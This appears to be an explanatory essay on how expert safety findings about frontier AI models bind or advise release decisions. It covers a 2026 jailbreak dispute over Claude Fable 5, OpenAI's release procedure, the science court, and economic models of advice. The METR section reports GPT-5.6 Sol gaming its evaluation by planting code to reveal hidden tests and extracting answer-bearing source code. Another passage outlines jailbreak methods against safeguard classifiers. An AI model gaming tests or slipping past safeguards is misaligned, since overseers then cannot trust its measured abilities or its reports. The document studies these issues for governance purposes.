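# Binding and Advisory Expert Findings on the Safety of Frontier AI Models

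## What an expert safety panel finds, and who decides

Developers of the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and often ask outside experts to do the same. The experts may report that a model can break into a computer network, or that its safeguards fail against a certain kind of prompt. The company's own leadership usually decides what to do about the findings, but sometimes its board does, and in June 2026 a government department did. Depending on the rules, the decision-maker may be free to ignore the report, may have to respond to it, or may have to accept it as true.

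### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of one new model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners who defend important software, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. These were chiefly classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like work on a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past such safeguards. It is called universal if it unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour and narrow if it unblocks something specific.

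On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had jailbroken Fable 5. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next afternoon the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, unless it obtained an export licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) called the order the first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June.

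The government made little of its evidence public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which of those uses the models enabled. The fullest official account came in a post on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser. He wrote that a "highly credible" partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* contains a much stronger claim, that the workaround opened the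 full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic published more, though nearly all of it was its own work. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), released on the evening of the order, said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied more fully on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had tested weaker models on the same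 task, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, but every model that Anthropic tried could do the same. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms on ordinary coding work.

This is the right sort of test, because it measures what the jailbreak adds for an attacker who already has other tools. But Anthropic picked the comparison models and ran the trials itself, while one of its products was off the market. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, was the only named outsider to publicly back its reading. She had received the Amazon report from Anthropic, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

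Before any of this, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the release, includes the institute's conclusions. The model completed an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 21 of 23, and no model the institute had tested completed the attack. Mythos 5 also failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. The institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside.

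Those results describe what the underlying model can do. The dispute in June was about whether Fable 5's safeguards kept users from accessing that ability, and the earlier evidence on that was more mixed. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. But UK AISI had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS that cites Anthropic's own report. Both statements can be true, because a jailbreak that works on long tasks may not work on every kind of request, but neither establishes how serious Amazon's technique was.

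No neutral body settled how severe the jailbreak was. The nearest candidate was the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the federal government but belongs to the department that issued the order. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's own summary of their verdict. On 26 June, CNAS still described the jailbreak's severity as contested. Lutnick then withdrew the controls, citing his export bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. When the product came back, the public still had no independent account of what the jailbreak had exposed.

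### Findings, recommendations and decisions

Much of the argument in June mixed questions that an expert panel would have to separate. Both sides accepted that Amazon's prompts had drawn output from Fable 5 that its safeguards should have blocked. They disagreed about whether this gave an attacker anything new and whether it justified taking the model away from its users. A test can answer only the first of these questions. Anthropic itself separated the finding from the decision when it accepted that a narrow jailbreak might exist but denied that such a finding was cause for a recall.

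A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add stricter safeguards or stop. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes a model that gives meaningful help with known methods of attack from one that can run whole cyber operations by itself with new methods. It placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier but still added safeguards to the public version.

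In a finding of fact, a panel states what is the case and how confident it is, but not what anyone should do. "The model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts" is a finding. So is UK AISI's judgement about small, weakly defended networks, although it requires more inference from the data. A recommendation is the panel's advice to the decision-maker on what to do, such as holding the model back until a new classifier is ready. A decision is the action taken, such as Anthropic's release on 9 June or Lutnick's order three days later. The decision-maker may be a regulator or a release board, meaning any body inside or outside a company that rules on further training, internal use or release. An override is the decision-maker's rejection of a panel's finding or recommendation.

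Three organisations besides UK AISI and CAISI matter throughout. METR is an American research non-profit best known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. It also tested Mythos 5, and its results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model was still much worse at AI research than the company's human engineers. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers or users in pursuit of a goal. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. A scientific panel of independent experts advises it.

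### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's internal procedure, set out mainly in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, shows how far the people who establish facts can be separated from the people who decide. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

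Suppose OpenAI has trained a model with strong hacking skills. Staff evaluate it and compare the results with the thresholds. Under the first version of the framework, a Preparedness team was responsible for gathering evidence and proposing safeguards, and it reported to a Safety Advisory Group. The Preparedness team may no longer exist. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups.

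The Safety Advisory Group then reviews whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend that OpenAI deploy the model, test it further or strengthen its safeguards. Its members are OpenAI employees, and *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article, notes that the framework does not name them. The group's recommendations are only advisory. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and is the first in the process with the power to block deployment.

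The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership, and the framework gives it oversight of these decisions. According to *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* (Peters, The Verge, September 2024), the committee also has authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer sits on it. Leadership and the committee can therefore each hold a model back, but both are removed from the tests. The committee learns about the safety evaluations for a major release in briefings from company leadership, the same people whose decisions it oversees. An outside evaluator can supply evidence at the start of this process. If the committee is to act as a check, it matters whether that evidence reaches it in the evaluator's own words.

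### Five degrees of force

A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare the rules that might govern such evidence. An outside panel has tested a company's frontier model, Model M, and reports that the model completed a simulated network intrusion in 3 of 10 runs. The company's release board must now decide whether to release it. Ten runs is a small sample, though UK AISI's headline result for Mythos 5 was also based on ten. The standard binomial calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate, and a careful panel would include that range in its finding.

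In the weakest arrangement, the panel's finding is only advice. The board need not have asked for it and has no duty to follow it or respond. The chair can read the report, decide that a simulated network proves little about a real one, and release Model M on Monday without telling anybody why, so outsiders can't tell whether she is right.

A duty to consult requires only that the board have the experts' finding before it votes. This prevents the board from deciding in ignorance, but the board can still read the report and disregard it. OpenAI's written procedure looks roughly like a duty to consult that the company has placed on itself, with its own staff as the experts. Commerce was under a lighter rule in June. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that a letter like the one sent to Anthropic does not need their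 formal sign-off.

Under a duty to respond, the board must answer the finding and give reasons for any departure from it. It could write that its own staff repeated the intrusion test with the public version's safeguards switched on and that Model M failed all ten runs. The board may still release the model, and its reasons may be poor, but it has committed itself to a claim that someone with the necessary skill and access can check if they receive the answer.

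A presumption goes further and puts the burden of proof on the board. The finding stands unless the board rebuts it with evidence, so general doubts about simulated networks are not enough. The board would have to show, for example, that the panel had left a password in the test network by mistake, or that Model M succeeded only once in a hundred further runs. Such a rule must specify who judges the rebuttal. If the board judges its own, the presumption becomes more like a duty to respond.

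If the panel's finding is binding, the board must accept that Model M can complete the intrusion at the rate the panel reported, within the panel's stated uncertainty. The board may not release the model on the ground that the panel was wrong.

The board may still release the model, because a binding finding is not a veto. A veto is a power to stop a release regardless of the facts. Lutnick's order worked much like one, taking Fable 5 off the market without a published finding. A binding finding settles the facts but leaves the release decision to the board. The board could accept that Model M is dangerous and still release it because network defenders need the same skills, attackers already have equally good tools, or it thinks the profit is worth the risk. Some of these reasons are better than others, but the panel has no say over any of them. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily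 on 9 June, when it published UK AISI's conclusion that its model could attack small company networks and released the model the same day, with access limits on one version and classifiers on the other.

A binding finding acts like a veto only when another rule attaches a consequence to it. Suppose the company has promised never to release a model that completes a network intrusion in more than one run in ten. If the board must accept the panel's figure of 3 in 10 as the measure and must also keep the promise, it cannot release Model M. The panel has then in effect made the decision, though its finding covered only facts. A law could create the same link, and bills for mandatory review before release raise that possibility. The promise in this example is also badly drafted. The panel's interval starts at 7%, below the one-in-ten line, and the promise doesn't specify whether the threshold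 applies to the observed rate or the true one, or how much confidence is required.

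## The question put to the panel: facts, thresholds and values

The promise about Model M was hard to apply because its drafters had not settled what it measured. Settling what a statement measures was a large part of the science court, the fullest plan anyone has made for a body of experts to establish facts and leave the decision to others. Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who headed an industrial research laboratory, proposed the idea in the journal *Science* in 1967. In 1976 a task force he chaired for President Gerald Ford's administration turned it into a detailed procedure.

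### How the science court would have worked

Kantrowitz was thinking of what he called mixed decisions, in which officials have to act on both unsettled science and political or moral grounds. Governments usually took their scientific advice from committees. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), Kantrowitz distrusted these committees because members often arrived with fixed opinions and lacked public accountability. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a decision from the rest, keep those who judged the science apart from those who argued for a side, and publish the result. He added cross-examination in a second article in 1975.

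The task force's procedure started with a policy dispute that depended partly on facts. Interested groups would apply to argue a side, and the court would choose advocates from them much as an agency chooses contractors. Each side would then give a referee a list of factual claims with supporting evidence. The referee would have to find out which claims the other side already accepted and reword the rest until both sides agreed on what was in dispute.

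Only the disputed claims would go to a public hearing, where the advocates would present their evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists. These judges would come from neighboring fields, so they could follow the evidence but would probably not have taken a side. They would publish an opinion that listed the claims both sides accepted, gave a finding on each disputed claim where the evidence allowed one, and identified the claims where it did not. The opinion would not include policy advice.

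Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, notes that the judges' report would have had no legal standing, so it would not have been binding. Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, explained in the 1970s why scientists should not make the decision, in a passage reprinted in Mazur (1993), *The Science Court*. Scientists may be well placed to judge whether a dose of radiation would cause a given number of cancers, he wrote, but they have no "special wisdom or moral prerogative" to decide how many cancers a society should accept in exchange for electricity.

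There is good reason to keep the judges out of policy, but it does not justify letting officials reject their factual findings, since a binding finding is not a veto. The case against making the findings binding rested more on the risk that the judges would be wrong and that their authority would silence dissenting scientists. Critics were already comparing the court to the trial of Galileo, and a binding verdict would have made that comparison harder to rebut.

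For a few months the plan had strong support. About 250 people attended a meeting on it in Virginia in September 1976, and 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial by January 1977. Jimmy Carter had backed the general idea as a candidate, but after he replaced Ford, his White House had other priorities and let the trial drop. Jurs reports that Kantrowitz later blamed both politicians and scientists for refusing to create an institution "that might not be easy to control". The plan also faced objections that political support could not have resolved. The lawyer Richard Talbott argued that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute would probably already have an opinion on it. The physicist Barry Casper argued that nobody could choose the factual questions without making political choices.

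### Two disputes over power lines

Casper's objection proved important in Minnesota, where two utilities planned a 172-mile high-voltage line across farmland. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court in March 1977. His staff had sorted the farmers' complaints into compensation, the legality of the procedure for choosing the route, and health and safety. They wanted the court to consider only health and safety, and the utilities agreed. According to *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a 1978 Physics Today news page that also covered the science court, the farmers wanted the court to consider whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go and whether the utilities should have the power to take land. They also wanted the governor, rather than scientists, to be the judge. Perpich refused both requests, and the court never sat.

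Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed farmers in the protest and concluded that their main grievance was having to give up land, without their consent, for a public need they doubted, rather than health. Even a flawless finding on the health effects of electric fields would not have resolved that grievance.

The US Department of Energy had more success with a similar procedure in 1977, when it compared eleven designs for fusion reactors. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for weaknesses, and a panel scored the physics, the technology and the appeal of the finished reactor. The organiser, James Decker, complained that some critics had not taken the job seriously. Other critics accepted a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence, which opposing lawyers would not have done. Kantrowitz pointed out that the department could order people to take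 part, whereas Perpich could not. The department also chose the question and would make the decision itself, so it got an answer it could use. A regulator with power over the release of AI models would be in a similar position, although its question might still leave out other people's objections.

In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) describe a test of the referee's role alone, which they had first published in 1979. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, had warned in public hearings that a planned 765-kilovolt power line in New York State might harm people living near it. Mazur acted as referee between them and four experts who thought the line was safe, corresponding with both sides by letter.

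Marino and Becker first claimed that fields from high-voltage power lines can cause biological effects in people, that they are likely to do so, and that nobody can show a likely effect to be harmless. The other experts called this vague and untestable. "Biological effects" covers almost anything, "likely" has no cut-off, and refuting a claim that something can happen requires showing that it never does. In their second draft, which was much more specific, Marino and Becker claimed that people who lived with a line's field for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from an unexposed group in growth, signs of stress, nervous and heart function, and behaviour. They also gave examples of how to measure each. Two of the other experts found this clear enough to deny. A third wanted the strength of the field and a complete list of measurements, since otherwise Marino and Becker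 could keep proposing new measurements whenever the old ones showed no difference. The fourth did not comment.

Mazur also found that one expert had never held a view that Marino and Becker had attributed to him. The two camps had been arguing for three years with almost no direct contact.

The exercise was small, with six experts and no hearing, and two of its three authors were parties to the dispute. But anyone can compare the two drafts and see that the second is easier to test. Mazur then tried to arrange a debate, but the line's defenders refused. Some feared that it would lend Marino credibility, and one feared that an untried court might "go wrong". After several more small trials, mostly at universities, Mazur reported that the side winning the policy fight had always been reluctant to take part. He also came to think that the court could do without judges, because existing data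 could not settle the few disputes that remained after the drafting. This second conclusion applies less well to AI, because a panel with access to a model can often get the missing data by running more tests, whereas measuring the effect of a power line on children's growth takes years.

The difficulty of proving a negative does carry over to AI models. Mazur and colleagues imagined a science court that had to decide whether apple juice is harmful. The judges could never rule out every possible illness, so they could report only that they had found no harm, and a careless reader might take this as a reason to doubt that apple juice is safe. With AI models, readers usually make the opposite mistake. When a developer reports that testers found no universal jailbreak, readers may conclude that none exists, though the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the testers searched.

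### The argument from the cost of error

Mazur and his co-authors did not claim that factual statements could be free of values. They thought it was enough to remove the blatant ones, and that values could stay if all sides shared them or if they were too subtle to affect a decision. A harder objection is that the two sides of a safety dispute often differ on a value judgment, how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

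In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner gives the classic argument that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never makes an empirical hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a question of values. Rudner would want much better evidence that a drug was free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles was sound.

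The first two premises are hard to deny, but the third is more open to attack. A critic could object that scientists avoid weighing consequences by following a convention, such as calling a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. But the convention is itself a compromise between false alarms and missed effects, and whoever applies it to a dangerous technology has chosen to use the same compromise there. A critic could also object that a scientist may believe something without any thought of acting on it. That may be true in a seminar, but a safety panel reports to a board that is about to act. If the panel answers "no" when asked whether Model M has dangerous hacking skills, it has already decided how much doubt to tolerate.

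Some critics go further. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk, a political theorist, rejects Kantrowitz's plan to settle the facts first and discuss values later, because she thinks people cannot debate the science apart from its use. Rudner's argument does not support quite so strong a claim. The statement that Model M finished an intrusion in 3 of 10 runs is true whether or not a board wants to release the model. Values enter when the panel moves from that result to a verdict. They also enter when somebody decides what counts as finishing, as the METR case below illustrates.

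### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. He observed that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions. A batch of vaccine may be pure enough for animals but not for children, so no single verdict on its purity would suit both uses.

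A little arithmetic shows what this gains. Suppose a board must either hold a model back or release it. Wrongly holding back a safe model costs C, releasing a dangerous one costs L, and a correct choice costs nothing. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and releasing it has an expected cost of p × L. The board does better to hold when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

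p > C / (C + L)

Suppose two panellists have read the same evidence and both put the probability of danger at 5%. The first thinks a dangerous release would be 9 times as bad as a needless delay, so her threshold for holding the model is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. She would release it, because the expected loss is 0.45C from release and 0.95C from holding, where C is the loss from a needless delay. The second thinks a dangerous release would be 49 times as bad, so his threshold is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. He would hold the model, because the expected loss from release is 2.45C, against the same 0.95C from holding.

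Suppose two panellists both put the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%, but the first uses a threshold of 10% for holding a model back and the second uses one below 5%. If the board asked them only whether the model was safe enough, they would give opposite answers, and the board would naturally conclude that they disagreed about the evidence. Votes can also hide a real disagreement about the evidence. A third panellist who put the chance at 15% and used the 10% threshold would vote with the second to hold the model back, although the third's estimate is three times the second's.

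Jeffrey's method avoids both confusions. The first two panellists would each report 5%, and the board or a legislature would supply the costs. The panel's estimate need not be very precise. A range of 3% to 8% is entirely below the first threshold and above the second, so a board with either view of the costs would know what to do. A range of 1% to 15% includes both thresholds, so the board could not decide from it under either view.

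The formula is crude. It leaves out intermediate options such as a limited release, and nobody has a good estimate of L for a disaster that has never happened. It also doesn't specify whose costs count, so a company that bears most of C but little of L will set a higher threshold than the public would.

Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% must accept the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure, so the same problem arises again. This may be logically correct, but the practical stakes are usually much lower. If the right figure is 6% rather than 5%, a board with a 10% threshold would make the same decision.

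Jeffrey's reply works less well for choices made before any probability is calculated. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists also risk harmful errors when they choose their methods and classify their raw evidence. In one of her examples, from research on the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes a study more likely to raise a false alarm, while leaving them out makes it more likely to miss a real danger. Anyone who then calculates a probability from the counts is relying on that choice, perhaps without knowing it.

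### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on writing and repairing software to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

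| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The confidence interval for the standard method ends at 40 hours, below both of the other estimates, because it covers only the uncertainty in the results under one scoring rule, not the uncertainty about which rule to use. A panel that reported "11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40" would be following Jeffrey's advice to give numbers instead of verdicts, but its readers would not know how much the estimate depended on the scoring rule.

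The choice is difficult partly because the three rules measure different things. Counting cheats as failures measures how much work the model does within the rules, which is roughly what an employer wants to know. Someone worried about a model escaping its developer's control has less reason to ignore what it achieves by breaking rules. But counting every cheat as a success goes too far, since a model that steals the answer to a long programming task hasn't shown that it can write the program, only that it can find the answer. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. A panel could narrow the choice by first deciding what it wanted to measure. If it was still unsure, Douglas's argument implies that it would have to consider which error would be worse.

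METR published all three estimates but regarded none of them as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is reasonable on that evidence, but it is a yes-or-no judgment without a probability, so Rudner's argument applies in full. Readers cannot tell how much doubt METR would have accepted before answering differently.

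The cheating was also relevant to more than one question. It made the model's abilities harder to measure, and it was bad behaviour in itself. But METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide them. If the panel had been asked only whether the model was safe, it would have had to combine all these findings into a single answer.

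### Writing the question

"Is Model M safe to release?" is therefore a poor question. It calls for a measurement, a forecast of harm and a view about acceptable risk, and the answer will not reveal which of them decided it. A board could ask this instead:

> Can the release candidate of Model M, with its classifiers switched off, complete this simulated network intrusion in more than one run in ten, after three testers have spent two weeks improving its prompts and tools? Give the probability that the true success rate is above one in ten, with a range. Answer yes if that probability is above 10%.

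The question has to identify the exact version of the model because developers often keep changing a model after outsiders have tested it. It also has to specify the safeguards because a test of the underlying model does not establish what users can get from the public version, as the Fable 5 dispute showed. METR in effect asked for both kinds of evidence when it tested the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a version it called "railfree".

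The amount of effort put into a test matters most when the model fails it. If three people work for two weeks and still can't get Model M to show a skill, that is some evidence that it lacks the skill, but failure after an afternoon is hardly any. The terms of the test should also specify the agent software and the instructions, because METR believes both can affect how often a model cheats. They should also set out how to score cheating before anyone knows whom each scoring rule would favour.

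The threshold in the question is one in ten, and it applies to the true success rate, not the observed one. The answer can still reverse depending on the standard of proof. If Model M's true rate were exactly one in ten, it would succeed three or more times in ten runs about 7% of the time. A panel that followed the 5% convention would report that 3 successes in 10 had not shown the rate to be above one in ten, whereas one that asked which was more probable would very likely say that it was above. If the panel began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, it would conclude that the probability of a true rate above one in ten was about 98%. That assumption favours a finding above the threshold, because it puts 90% of the probability there before the first run, and the panel should have to disclose it. Mazur and colleagues warned of the same problem with an imaginary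 study of radiation and cancer, whose result just missed the 5% cut-off and so officially counted as no effect.

The 10% in the question's last sentence is the kind of standard of proof that the formula C/(C + L) gives. It suits a board that thinks wrongly clearing the model would be nine times as bad as wrongly flagging it. Because the board has made that value judgment openly and in advance, the panel can answer yes or no without deciding for itself how much doubt to accept. Rudner showed that somebody has to make this judgment, but the board can make it instead of the experts.

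Asking the panel for a probability as well as a verdict lets another decision-maker, who faces different consequences from a wrong decision, use the same finding. The panel also needs to be able to report that the evidence does not permit a finding, as the science court's judges could. METR did something similar for the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. In that case, a panel that had to answer yes or no would have had to pick a scoring rule without knowing whether it was the right one.

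## When a decision-maker gains by following advice

A board may not act on a panel's answer, even if the question was well drafted. It has good reason to believe the panel and follow its advice when the two want the same thing, but if their aims differ, the panel may be tempted to slant its answer, and a board that knows this will discount it. Economists have used simplified models to work out how much information the two sides lose this way and when the decision-maker would do better to give up control.

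### Why advice turns vague

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an expert who knows something that a decision-maker needs to know. The expert can claim anything without penalty and the decision-maker cannot check it, a situation that economists call cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. In every equilibrium, the expert knows the exact value but in effect reveals only which of several ranges it lies in. The advice becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

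Suppose a regulator has to choose how widely a developer may release a new model, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (release to everyone without restrictions). The best choice for the public, x, depends on how dangerous the model is. The developer knows x. The regulator doesn't, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the regulator chooses y, its loss is (y − x)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The developer wants a somewhat wider release than the public does, and its loss is (y − x − b)², where b is 0.1. (The arithmetic is simpler if choices may run slightly past the ends of the scale.)

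No precise report of x from the developer is credible. If the regulator believed every report, a developer that knew x was 0.4 would report 0.5 to get the release it wanted. A regulator that expected this would subtract 0.1 from every report, the developer would then add 0.2, and so on without end.

A vague report can be. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", depending on whether x is below or above some cutoff t. On hearing "low" the regulator chooses the middle of the lower range, t/2, and on hearing "high" it chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. The developer will stick to the cutoff only if it is indifferent between the two words when x is exactly t. Its preferred release, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the regulator's two choices:

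t + b = (t/2 + (1 + t)/2) / 2

This gives t = 1/2 − 2b, or 0.3 when b is 0.1. The regulator chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A developer that knows x is 0.3 would like the regulator to choose 0.4, which is 0.25 from each of those choices. It prefers to say "low" when x is below 0.3 and "high" when x is above 0.3, so both reports are truthful.

The two ranges have lengths 0.3 and 0.7. When x is equally likely to be anywhere in a range and the regulator picks the middle, its average loss is the length squared, divided by 12. Weighting each range by its probability gives an average loss of (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. With no advice the regulator would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12 on average, or about 0.083, so even this vague advice removes nearly two-thirds of the loss. But the upper range is so wide that a regulator who hears "high" learns little about whether a model is suitable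 for a limited release or for everyone.

The developer is also worse off when its reports are vague. Its average loss is about 0.041, but would be 0.01 if it could prove that its reports were honest. A developer whose interests are close to the public's therefore has its own reason to want outsiders to be able to check its reports.

*Optimal limited authority for principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) gives the limit on how finely an expert can report in this example. An equilibrium with n ranges exists only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1. At b = 0.1 that allows two ranges, and at b = 0.01 it allows seven. Once b reaches 0.25, even "low" and "high" are no longer credible, and the regulator learns nothing. An equilibrium in which the regulator ignores the developer always exists too, so these figures are the most that unverifiable advice can achieve.

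### Handing over the decision

The regulator could instead let the developer decide. The developer would always choose x + b, and the regulator would lose b², or 0.01, which is less than a third of the 0.031 it loses if it keeps control and listens to advice. With two ranges, the regulator's loss from advice is b² + 1/48, so it is always higher than the loss from delegation. Finer advice, which is possible only at smaller values of b, still leaves the regulator with a higher loss than delegation does. When b is between 0.25 and about 0.289, advice is worthless, but delegation is still better than deciding without it because b² is less than 1/12, the loss from deciding without advice. When b is higher than that, the regulator does better to keep the decision and choose 0.5.

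Wouter Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a decision-maker should hand control to a better-informed agent unless the conflict of interest between the two is large compared with the decision-maker's own uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

This apparent case for regulators leaving release decisions to developers depends heavily on b being small and known. A regulator that believed b was 0.1 when it was 0.4 would lose 0.16 by delegating, almost twice what it would lose by deciding without any information. The squared loss also treats a disaster as just a large error, which is hard to accept for a technology whose worst outcomes are irreversible.

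A decision-maker can also give up only part of its control. Kolotilin and colleagues consider one that rules out some options in advance but stays free to choose among the rest. Their example is university tenure, where the university commits itself to either promoting a lecturer or letting them go, which rules out many possible compromises. In the regulator's case, their formula for two options gives releases of 0.26 and 0.74. The developer then switches from recommending the narrower release to recommending the wider one when x is 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the regulator's loss falls from 0.031 to about 0.026. The advice is more balanced because the regulator can no longer fine-tune its response. Allowing a few more options can often reduce the loss further.

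The discussion so far assumes that the expert already has the relevant knowledge, but someone has to acquire it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's proposal. But if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, she will approve it because she might otherwise pick something worse. If a release board reads a two-page summary the night before a vote, whoever wrote the summary may have the real authority, even though the board has the formal authority.

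In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate both put effort into gathering information, but the subordinate's effort matters only when the boss hasn't learned enough to choose for herself. If her chance of learning enough rises from 20% to 80%, the share of cases in which his work counts falls from 80% to 20%, and he will do less of it. He may also withhold information that would help her investigate if he expects her to use it to overrule him. Giving him the decision makes him work harder, but he will make some choices she would not have made. Prestige and professional pride presumably keep many safety experts working regardless, but a panel whose findings a board routinely sets aside has little reason to spend another month looking for a jailbreak.

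### A board that leans toward release

The incentives reverse when the decision-maker is a company's release board and the adviser is an outside panel. Suppose the panel shares the public's aim and wants x, while the board wants x + 0.1 because the company earns money from a wider release and bears only part of the harm. The relevant measure is now the public's loss, (y − x)².

With no panel, the board knows nothing about x. It guesses 0.5, adds 0.1 because it leans toward release, and chooses 0.6. The public loses about 0.093, of which 1/12 comes from the board's ignorance and 0.01 from its lean toward release.

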